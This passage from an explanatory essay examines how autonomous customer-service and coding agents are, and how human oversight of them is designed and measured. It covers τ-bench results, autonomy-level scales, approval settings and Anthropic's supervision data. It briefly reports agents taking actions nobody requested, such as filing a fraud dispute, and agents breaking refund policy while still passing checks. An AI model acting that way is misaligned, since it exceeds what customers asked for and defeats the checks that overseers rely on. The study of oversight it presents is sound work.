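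These accounts don't establish whether the bot could detect that it lacked an answer. An out-of-scope detector might not have helped, because questions about logging in are routine for a software company. But a new bug had made the usual explanations wrong. Counting similar complaints might have revealed that, as might checking whether any document supported the supposed policy. Even then, the bot would have needed a suitable response, such as telling customers that it didn't know the cause and passing the complaint to an engineer.

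### Does detection make a chatbot autonomous?

Scripted bots can detect unfamiliar requests too. ELIZA printed a generic remark when it found no keyword, and a bot with fixed intents can send a stock apology whenever its classifier's confidence falls below a threshold. People chose the threshold and wrote the apology, so neither makes the bot more independent.

It still makes sense to associate detection with autonomy. Russell and Norvig's dung beetle can't tell that its ball is gone, so it can neither change course nor learn from the failure. A built-in rule to stop when the ball is missing would only give the beetle a better script. It would direct itself more if it could recognise problems that nobody had listed and work out what to do about each. Language models can do some of this. Version C could notice that a customer's photo shows a different lamp from the one in the order and ask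 about it, even though nobody had written a rule for mismatched photos.

Shops often use detection to limit what a chatbot does alone, since a person decides every escalated claim. But a shop with a good detector may also let the chatbot handle more of the remaining claims unsupervised. If the shop trusts version C to pick out the suspicious refunds, it can stop having a clerk approve the rest, and the chatbot then makes more decisions alone.

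## How does a chatbot decide and act in real time?

After version C accepts a claim as routine, it still has to find the order, apply the policy, pay the right amount and tell the customer. Programmers can fix that sequence in advance, or they can let the model choose each step based on the result of the previous one.

### Fixed workflows and model-chosen steps

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses "workflow" for a system that runs language models and tools along paths that programmers have coded. A workflow can use a language model at every step. For example, a model may classify each message as a question, a refund request or a technical problem, and the code then starts the procedure for that category. The model's output determines only which prewritten branch runs next.

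In a loop, the model picks the next action itself. The program around it can be very short:

1. Send the model the prompt, the conversation so far and the list of tools.
2. If the model returns a tool call, run the tool, add the result to the conversation and go back to step 1.
3. If the model returns a message, show it to the customer and wait.
4. Stop if the number of calls reaches a set limit.

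Nothing in this code refers to refunds. The shop could turn version C into a booking assistant by changing its prompt and tools.

Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are predictable, and loops for open-ended problems where the number of steps can't be known in advance. It warns that loops cost more and that their errors can compound. Aalto University's *From Chatbots to Agents*, a course page, adds that a model in a loop may only make the system slower, more expensive and less predictable when a simple fixed function can do the job. Such a function is often enough for parcel tracking, since one lookup by order number gives the answer.

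### One refund request in versions A and C

In version A, the customer with the cracked $38 lamp and no box chooses the "damaged item" button, and a programmer has already decided everything that happens next.

In version C, the same request might go like this:

1. *Read the message.* The customer describes the crack and the missing box. The model interprets this as a refund request.
2. *Choose a tool.* The model calls the order lookup.
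3. *Read the result.* The order contains two lamps, at $38 and $45, which the courier delivered four days ago.
4. *Choose again.* The model asks which lamp broke and requests a photo. Once it has both answers, it searches the policy, which allows refunds for damaged goods within 30 days and has no rule about boxes.
5. *Act.* The model treats the missing box as no obstacle and calls the refund tool with the order number, the item and the amount. The software checks that $38 is within the $50 limit and pays.
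6. *Reply.* The tool's result confirms the payment, and the model writes a message telling the customer.
7. *Stop.* Because the model has returned a message and not another tool call, the software waits for the customer.

| Decision | Who makes it in version A | Who makes it in version C | Moved from programmer to model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the request is about | Customer, from the programmer's list | Model | Partly |
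| What to look up, and in what order | Programmer | Model | Yes |
| Whether the information is sufficient | Programmer | Model | Yes |
| What to do when no rule fits | Programmer, by offering no option | Model | Yes |
| Whether to pay, ask, refuse or escalate | Programmer, who ruled out payment | Model | Yes |
| Which item and amount to enter | Does not arise | Model, up to $50 | New decision |
| How to word the reply | Programmer | Model | Yes |
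| When to stop | Programmer | Model, within the limit on calls | Mostly |
| Which tools exist and how much they can pay | Programmer | Programmer | No |

Some of these decisions matter much more than others. It makes little difference whether version C reads the policy or the order first, but its judgement about the missing box costs the shop $38.

The order of steps can also matter. In the simulated shop that Yao and colleagues built, an agent can exchange items from an order only once, so it has to list every item the customer wants to exchange before it calls the tool. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, exchanged one item for a customer who wanted to exchange two, and then could not exchange the other. A programmer who knew the rule could have written a workflow that always asked for the full list before making an exchange.

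### Speed and discretion

A fast reply doesn't show that a chatbot is autonomous. Version A replies almost instantly. Version C has more discretion but is slower, because it may need several model calls before it can answer.

Many deployed agents don't need to respond quickly. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey responses about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the respondents who answered a question about delay, 66% could accept responses that took minutes or longer. Only five of the 20 teams interviewed needed their system to respond in real time.

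A more useful test is whether a consequential choice takes effect before a person could review it. Suppose programmers gave version A a rule to refund any damaged item under $50. It would pay faster than version C, with no more supervision, but staff could have reviewed the rule in the code months earlier. Version C decides to overlook this customer's missing box only seconds before it sends the money, which leaves staff no time to review that decision.

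The shop can hold each refund until the next day to allow time for review, but it also needs enough staff time to check them. If version C proposes 400 refunds a day and a clerk spends three minutes on each, checking them all takes 20 hours. One clerk working eight hours can check 160, so the other 240 go out unchecked.

A reply can have consequences even when the chatbot makes no tool call. If version B wrongly tells a customer that the shop will pay for return postage, the customer may post the lamp before anyone reads the transcript.

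### Live speech and scheduled checks

During a phone call, a voice agent has to judge quickly whether a caller's "uh-huh" is an interruption, whether a pause means the caller has finished, and whether a voice in the background is speaking to it. *τ-voice*, a test from Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, simulates this with a caller and an agent who can speak at the same time. The two exchange sound in slices of a fifth of a second, and the test adds street noise, accents and poor phone-line audio.

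A small mishearing can ruin a whole call. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, an announcement of this and other new tests, an agent may mishear one letter of a confirmation code and then be unable to verify the caller's identity. It may also miss a "yes" in the noise and keep asking for confirmation.

A person cannot approve each sentence a chatbot speaks on a live call without causing long silences, so the chatbot has to choose its words without review. The shop can decide separately whether a person must approve actions such as refunds, since a payment can wait. The chatbot can tell the caller that a colleague will confirm the refund by text message.

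Some actions begin without a message from a customer. The shop might start version C at two o'clock every morning to look for parcels the courier has not scanned for ten days. The timer is ordinary automation, because a programmer chose the hour. A script could then refund every such order, whereas version C might read the courier's notes and refund only some. If the shop gave version C a tool for scheduling its next check, the model would also decide when to act.

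When a shop processes refunds at two in the morning, no customer is there to point out that the parcel arrived yesterday. But the shop can leave the refunds pending until a clerk reads the list at nine, because nobody is waiting for an answer. Fifteen of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied could work without somebody waiting, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

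### How τ-bench tests an agent's decisions

An agent can reach the right result by many routes, so a tester can't just compare its steps with a model answer. Yao and colleagues designed τ-bench to check the result instead. Its retail part has 115 tasks and a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

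In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order. The customer has instructions to choose whichever saves more money but to ask for both amounts. To complete the task correctly, the agent must make only one change to the database, recording the return of the bottle, and must include both $54.04 and $41.64 in its messages. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the expected one and searches the messages for the two figures. The wording, the number of lookups and the order of the conversation can all vary.

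To measure consistency, the researchers run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimated chance that k trials would all succeed is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For a task with six successes in eight trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%. The more lenient measure pass@k, common in tests of programming, asks for at least one success in k trials, and for the same task pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%. Programmers can generate several solutions and keep the one that passes their tests. A customer usually gets one attempt, so pass^k suits customer service better.

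GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, succeeded in 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Of 36 retail failures caused by the agent, 55% involved wrong details in a tool call or wrong information for the customer. Another 25% were wrong decisions, and the rest left part of a request undone. Removing the written policy reduced GPT-4o's airline score from 33.2% to 10.8% but its retail score only from 61.2% to 56.8%. The model seems to have handled most retail tasks by common sense, so the airline tasks tested rule-following better.

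### Successors, later scores and known flaws

In τ-bench, only the agent has tools. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom helpdesk where the simulated customer has tools too, such as a switch for airplane mode on a simulated phone. The agent has to work out the fault and talk the customer through the repair. Scores were around 20 percentage points lower than when the agent controlled all the tools, so part of the difficulty lay in guiding the customer.

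Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes a harder banking test from March 2026. The agent has to search 698 documents, and a typical task requires nine to ten tool calls and information from about 19 documents. Even when given the relevant documents, the best model at launch scored only about 40%. Models often took the right actions but then added unrequested ones, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

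| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o, 35.2% (2024) | GPT-5.5, 79.5% on 26 tasks without known errors |
| Telecom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 49% (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6, 99.3% |
| Banking | GPT-5.2, 25.5% (March 2026) | GPT-5.5, 37.4% |
| Voice | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.0, 30% (August 2025) | xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0, 67% (April 2026) |

The later airline figure comes from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The telecom figure comes from LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a third-party list, and deserves less confidence. Voice and text agents get the same tasks, and the best text agents score about 85%.

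Part of the improvement on the older tests came from correcting them. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. GPT-5.2 scored 51.6% in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and 67.7% in *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves out those 24. *MAD-OPD* (2026) counts more than 75 fixes to airline and retail tasks in the current release. Scores from before the fixes are therefore a poor baseline for scores from after them.

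The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues put the error rate at 40% in retail, including 12% critical errors, and at 16% in telecom, including 6% critical errors. The telecom simulation is more reliable because its tools restrict what the customer can do. The voice test is also limited because it is only in English and its accents come from a speech synthesiser.

Checking the final database can also miss policy violations. An agent that returned the water bottle without asking the customer to confirm would break the policy and still pass. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having another language model read the full record of each run. They tested 15 models, and the most common violation for all of them was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules much less often, but the language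 model judging them could have made mistakes.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose an assistant handles 90% of requests correctly. If every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Long jobs have the same problem inside a single request. If each step goes right 99% of the time, the steps are independent and any mistake ruins the job, then fifty steps succeed with probability

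0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

To succeed 95% of the time over fifty steps, the assistant would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. This is one reason the research organisation METR rates models by the length of task they can complete, which it calls their time horizon.

The independence assumption often fails when an agent repeats the same task. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of success on every attempt, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, but Yao and colleagues measured almost 25%. The tasks differed in difficulty. For example, an agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and succeeds 20% of the time at the others averages 60%, but its pass^8 is 50%. Likewise, GPT-5.5 had a pass^4 of 20.6% on the banking test, where an equal and independent chance on every task would have given about 2%.

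When certain kinds of request usually fail, the shop's staff can identify them and send them to a clerk. But if eight different customers' requests arrive at random and the assistant handles 90% of such requests correctly, the chance that all eight get the right result is still 43%. A shared cause, such as a faulty price list, can make many requests fail together.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task five times, call the share of successes p, and give the task a score of (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.83 on the 26 corrected airline tasks. An agent would get that average if, for example, one of its five runs had a different result on seven tasks and all five runs had the same result on the other 19. Across the 15 models, agents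 tended to use similar actions across runs but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, though it rose more on the airline tasks than on a test of general web research.

Checking can greatly improve these odds. Let e be the chance of an error at each step and d the share of errors that a check catches. If the model gets one more try after a caught error, with the same chance of getting it wrong, the remaining error per step is

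e(1 − d) + e × d × e

If a chatbot has a 1% chance of error at each step, and a check catches 80% of errors and has the chatbot retry those steps once, the error rate falls to about 0.21% per step. The chance of getting through fifty steps without an error then rises from 61% to 90%. If the check catches only 20% of errors, that chance rises only to 67%. A model that checks its own work may catch similarly few errors, because whatever made it misread a policy may mislead it again. For a refund total, calculating the amount in ordinary code is a better check.

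Tools catch some mistakes automatically. If version C enters an order number that doesn't exist, the lookup returns an error, and the model can ask the customer again. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail at a rate of 20%, most models did almost as well as before. A harmless rewording of the request often affected them more. Recovery is harder when the tool doesn't return an error. If the model refunds $45 for the wrong lamp instead of $38 for the right one, the refund tool will still accept the request.

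Retrying can also refund a customer twice. If the payment service issues a refund but its confirmation gets lost, version C may treat the refund as failed and send it again. Programmers can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service ignore repeats. They also need to make the system check the amount before it issues the refund, because after that the shop would have to try to recover the money.

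### What companies deploy

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed didn't let the model choose the main sequence of steps. Sixteen of the 20 systems used structured workflows. One of them helps clinicians get insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order, though the model has some freedom within each stage. Only one system explored without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated environment where its work had to pass strict automated tests.

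The teams said they restricted their systems to keep them reliable. Some gave agents read-only access, and others required approval at critical steps. In the survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for about ten steps or fewer before a person stepped in, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

The figures on steps are weaker evidence of supervision than they may seem, because the study calls the interruption "human intervention" in some places and "user intervention" in others, and a chatbot waits for its user after every reply. Version C, for example, made three tool calls to refund the lamp, with a pause for the customer's photo. It would count as a system with few steps even if no employee ever saw the refund.

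The sample also has limits. Pan and colleagues found many participants through their own professional networks, only 60 respondents answered the question about steps, and the data end in November 2025. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Some teams may well have let better models make more decisions since then. The bank that Stoianov and colleagues describe has already replaced its fixed paths with a loop.

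Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability a system needs should depend on whether a person reviews its output. A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, whereas a customer-service bot's action may be final. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably could therefore be useful as a coding assistant but unacceptable in customer service.

A shop that wants the flexibility of version C with less of that risk can return some decisions to its programmers. They could fix the order in which the assistant looks up the purchase, requests a photo and checks the policy. They could also have ordinary code copy the price from the purchase record into the refund. The model would still interpret the customer's message, judge the photo and write the reply. It would also decide whether a missing box matters, unless the programmers wrote a rule for that.

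## How is the remaining human oversight measured?

Two shops may both claim that a clerk oversees version C, even if one clerk approves every refund and the other has never opened the log she has access to. Researchers have tried to measure these differences by rating how people designed a system, reading its code, and counting what people do once it is running.

### Ten levels, then four functions

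The best-known rating scale comes from work on undersea robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Their table ran to three pages, so most later writers use a condensed version:

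1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

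Simmler and Frischknecht's automation scale covers much of the same range in five steps. The longer list is more detailed about payments that a clerk can't prevent. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what she learns afterwards. If a shop moves version C from level 7 to level 9, she still can't prevent a bad refund, but she is less likely to find out about it while the shop could still get the money back.

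A single level also has to summarise several different jobs. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. For version C with a clerk who approves every refund, the ratings might be:

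| Function | What happens | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Version C looks up the order and the policy | High |
| Analysing it | Version C compares the photo with the order | High |
| Selecting a decision | Version C recommends a refund and the clerk approves it | Middle |
| Carrying it out | The refund tool pays as soon as she approves | High |

On the ten-level scale, this arrangement would just be a 5, but the four ratings also show that the clerk decides using information that version C selected. If version C's summary leaves out the customer's five earlier damage claims, she may approve a refund that she would have questioned if she had opened the order history herself. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

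Some researchers doubt that such scales are worth keeping. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, question why design guidance depends so heavily on a model of doubtful predictive value, and whether levels of automation help anyone design or run a highly automated system. Other critics object that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control. Both can increase, for example if a shop gives version C more to do and also gives the clerk a better screen for stopping it.

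I think the scales are still useful as descriptions. A new clerk can learn from "Level 6" that she has a limited time to object, but she can't use it to predict how many wrong refunds will get past her.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapted the idea to systems built on language models. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's remaining role.

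| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | Full control |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the plan or take over a task |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences when the agent asks | Can pause the agent and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on important actions and supplies passwords or missing details | Can approve or reject |
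| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | Can switch everything off |

A single example agent illustrates all five levels of autonomy. At every level it has the same model and tools, and the same request to help somebody understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the user searches the web and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent does the research and asks the user what the report should contain. At level 4, it chooses the format itself and asks only for confirmation. The example shows that designers can change a system's autonomy without changing its capability.

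The refund assistants are hard to rate because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. The customer makes that request, but the clerk provides the shop's oversight, so it makes sense to rate both.

| Arrangement | Customer's role | Clerk's role |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | Operator, within the menu | Observer |
| Version B | Operator | Observer |
| Version C or D, clerk approves each refund | Between consultant and approver | Approver |
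| Version C or D, refunds go out without approval | Between consultant and approver | Observer |

The customer with the cracked lamp has some control over version C. It asks which lamp broke, and the customer can say they would rather have a replacement. But customers use this control for their own benefit, so they will probably speak up if version C refunds too little and probably won't if it refunds too much. A high degree of customer involvement is therefore weak evidence that the shop is well protected.

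The scale's lowest role, "observer", also overstates the oversight provided by a clerk who never reads the log. The scale doesn't distinguish version D from version C either, because saving notes and retraining don't change who approves a refund.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find out which level an agent is at. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, they rate it at level 5. If it doesn't, they move down the scale, giving it more help at each level until it succeeds. A standby user, who can be a person or another AI system, first approves or rejects the agent's actions, then at the next level answers its questions and gives advice, and so on.

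Suppose testers require version C to handle 90% of a set of refund claims correctly. It gets 78% right alone, 86% when a clerk approves or rejects its proposals, and 93% when it can also ask the clerk how to apply the policy. They would rate it at level 3. But if the shop then installed a better model that got 91% right alone, the rating would rise to level 5, even if the clerk still had to approve every refund. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is hard to square with the researchers' own view that autonomy is a design choice. A shop could use the test to decide how much oversight to provide, but the rating wouldn't show how much it provides now.

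### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat products with tools, five agents that operate a web browser, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work.

| Kind of product | Usual levels |
|---|---|
| Chat products | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 4 to 5 |
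| Business platforms while someone sets up an agent | 1 to 2 |
| Agents from those platforms once they are running | 3 to 5 |

Chat products mostly scored low because they perform one set of actions and then wait for the next message. But ordinary chat may be at level 1 while a "deep research" mode in the same product can work at levels 3 to 5. The index puts ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its users, at levels 2 to 4. It needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as making a payment. The index rates Perplexity's Comet browser at levels 4 to 5 because users can't easily steer it once it has started a task.

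A shop would most likely build version C on one of the business platforms. An employee may spend an afternoon choosing every trigger and permission, and the agent may then run for months, starting whenever an email arrives. On HubSpot's Breeze, for example, actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically can work in the background without approval. A manager who saw only a demonstration of the set-up screen would overestimate how much control staff have later.

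The index also lists the controls that each company describes. Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had none, although they could work unattended. Ten showed users a detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning, and six showed only a summary of the reasoning. On some business platforms, staff could only stop all of their agents at once, so a shop could not suspend its refund agent while another kept answering questions about deliveries.

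The researchers based these ratings on public documents and demonstrations and didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. If the index lists no stop button for a product, the product may still have one that the documents don't mention. The researchers rated the most capable agent that a customer could easily set up on each platform, so a cautious shop may run the same software at a lower level.

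### Reading the code

Software has to contain a definite setting for who approves what, even where documents are vague. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating agents from their code without running them, which costs less than a live test and can't cause an accident. It examines the code that connects a language model to its tools and to other agents, and scores five attributes at three levels each. Two attributes concern impact, or what the system can affect, and three concern oversight.

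| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Isolated from the machine it runs on | Open access to the internet and that machine |
| Oversight: order of work | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with a set end | No set end |
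| Oversight: person in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight: visibility | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

The researchers tried this on ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen, open-source software for making agents. A rater can check the code for AutoGen's human_input_mode setting, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". The other attributes have similar markers, such as a limit on the number of rounds in a conversation between agents.

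Three researchers rated each application. Eight of the ten received the highest autonomy rating for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and in seven, most or all of the parts never consulted the user. The paper's text and its table of results are inconsistent about visibility, but according to the table, all ten kept logs or gave users better visibility than logs provide.

The raters' agreement matters because a measurement that changes with the person reading the code isn't much use. The researchers used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

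κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. If raters agreed 76% of the time when chance alone would give 33%, kappa would be about 0.64, which was the study's overall value. Kappa was 0.65 for the person in the loop, but 0.47 for visibility and 0.30 for actions. Developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, so even people who read the code may disagree about what an application can do.

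A setting for human input can also mislead. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, but developers can have it continue if nobody replies within a set time. In a system with several agents, one may consult the user reliably while the others work unsupervised. The score also counts all consultation equally. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click, and concede that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

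A shop can't learn most of what it wants to know about its clerk from the code either. An inspector could find the $50 limit in version C's refund tool and the line that holds each refund for approval, but the code wouldn't show whether the clerk spends three minutes or three seconds on a claim, or whether anyone is on duty at the weekend.

Developers in the pilot mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, though Composio, one of the ten applications, consistently switched off the default that isolates the agent's code from the machine it runs on. If most shops likewise keep the approval setting their chatbot software comes with, the software company greatly influences how much oversight their clerks provide.

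### How people supervise a coding agent

Learning how people use the controls they have requires studying a system in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) does this using the company's own data from late 2025 and early 2026. It defines an agent as any AI system with tools for taking actions, and uses "autonomy" loosely for how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight. Some of the data come from Claude Code, a coding agent whose sessions Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The rest come from the interface other companies use to build products on Claude, where Anthropic can see individual tool calls but can't reliably link them into sessions.

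In Claude Code, a turn starts when Claude begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted by the user. From late September 2025 to early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly all percentiles below the 99th also hardly changed. The increase therefore came from a small number of very long turns, and the typical user left Claude alone for no longer than before.

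The longest turns became somewhat shorter again after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the mix of users may have changed, since their number doubled between January and mid-February, and that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

The length of a turn is a rough measure of independence. A faster model takes shorter turns even if nobody supervises it more closely. Version C could send three refunds in a minute without review, while a coding agent might spend 45 minutes on a draft that a programmer then reads line by line.

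Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change its settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic explains the combination as a change in how users oversee the agent. Users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, because they can reject the next one, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. In the terms used for version C, users move from being in the loop to being on the loop. This is plausible, but the data don't rule out other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder jobs that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people who keep using the product for 750 sessions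 may have been more trusting than those who stopped after ten.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons, 35% of these stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Counting only interruptions would miss much of the contact between the agent and its user. But more questions aren't necessarily better, since the agent may ask about the wrong things.

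In June, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) added a different measure, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and labeled each by who made it. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction led to around ten actions, or about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions and about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions.

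The June study didn't update the figures on approvals and interruptions, but it helps relate them to the number of actions taken. If a turn contains ten actions and users interrupt 9% of turns, they step in about once every 110 actions. This estimate is rough because the two studies cover different periods and groups of users. It also doesn't cover sessions that run without a person taking part, which the June study left out even though they account for a substantial share of use.

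The division of decisions would also be a good measure for a refund assistant. In version C, the shop's staff make nearly all the planning decisions in advance, by writing the policy and setting the limit. The model makes nearly all the rest. A shop that counted only approvals would miss the control staff have through the policy.

### What a million tool calls can show

Anthropic had Claude label 998,481 tool calls from the other companies' products. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8%, about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

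The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic's staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Suppose it makes that mistake in a share f of the calls that had no human involvement. The true share of calls with a person involved is then

h = (0.73 − f) / (1 − f)

If f is 10%, h is 70%, and if f is 30%, h falls to about 61%. These figures are only examples, because Anthropic hasn't given a value for f in its main account. Errors may also run in the other direction, because a company can have staff review an agent's work later in a system Anthropic doesn't see.

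As in Pan and colleagues' survey, the person involved may also be a customer, whose replies a shop would hardly count as oversight.

The 0.8% is also a share of tool calls, so it can understate how many jobs include an irreversible action. If an agent makes 50 lookups and then one irreversible payment on every job, only about 2% of its calls are irreversible, but all of its jobs include one. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, as coding agents often do. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and customer service for no more than a few per cent.

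We also can't combine the two percentages, because the 27% of calls without a person might include almost all of the irreversible ones or almost none. For a refund assistant, we need to know how many actions nobody reviewed and nobody can undo. One discouraging clue is that people were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% of those for complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

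All of these figures come from one company's models, and Claude assigned the labels. Some of the riskiest calls seem to come from security tests, not live systems. The study is better evidence about how programmers supervised Claude in early 2026 than about how shops supervise chatbots.

### Why a time horizon doesn't measure independence

People often cite METR's time horizon as a measure of autonomy. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, for which it knows or estimates how long skilled people take. It then fits a curve to the results, to find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. We can write such a curve as

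P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the formula gives 50%. If a model has a horizon of five hours and b is 1, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks that take a person 75 minutes.

The hours measure how difficult the task is, not how long the model runs, so a model with a five-hour horizon might finish such a task in 20 minutes. Anthropic cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 alongside its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. METR tests models with no person to consult and no real consequences, whereas in Claude Code people interrupt and the software stops to ask questions.

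Nevertheless, Anthropic concludes from its evidence as a whole that people give models less independence than the models could handle. That may be right, but a median turn of 45 seconds is weak support for it, because many people may have asked for something that takes 45 seconds.

METR's measure has also become less informative about the best models. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR doesn't appear to have published a horizon for GPT-6 Astra.

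A longer horizon may persuade a shop to supervise less, but it doesn't itself reduce supervision. If the shop doubled the horizon of version C's model and still had the clerk approve every refund, she would have as much control over payments as before. METR's measurement is still relevant to autonomy as Lassiter and Bent define it, which is an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance.

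### Two shops with the same containment rate

Companies that run support chatbots often report the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without being handed to a member of staff. The rate doesn't measure whether staff check what the chatbot does in those conversations. Suppose two shops each have 1,000 chats in a week and 800 end without a handoff, so both have a containment rate of 80%. In each shop, 300 of those 800 chats include a refund. A clerk at the first shop approves every refund without joining the chat, while nobody checks the refunds at the second.

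| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 80% | 80% |
| Refunds in contained chats | 300 | 300 |
| Refunds that a clerk approved first | 300 | 0 |
| Staff time, at three minutes each | 15 hours | 0 |

The clerk in the first shop can prevent 300 payments while the staff in the second can't prevent any, but neither customers nor anyone comparing the two rates can see this difference. The rate also makes the first shop look more automated than it is, because it leaves out 15 hours of human work.

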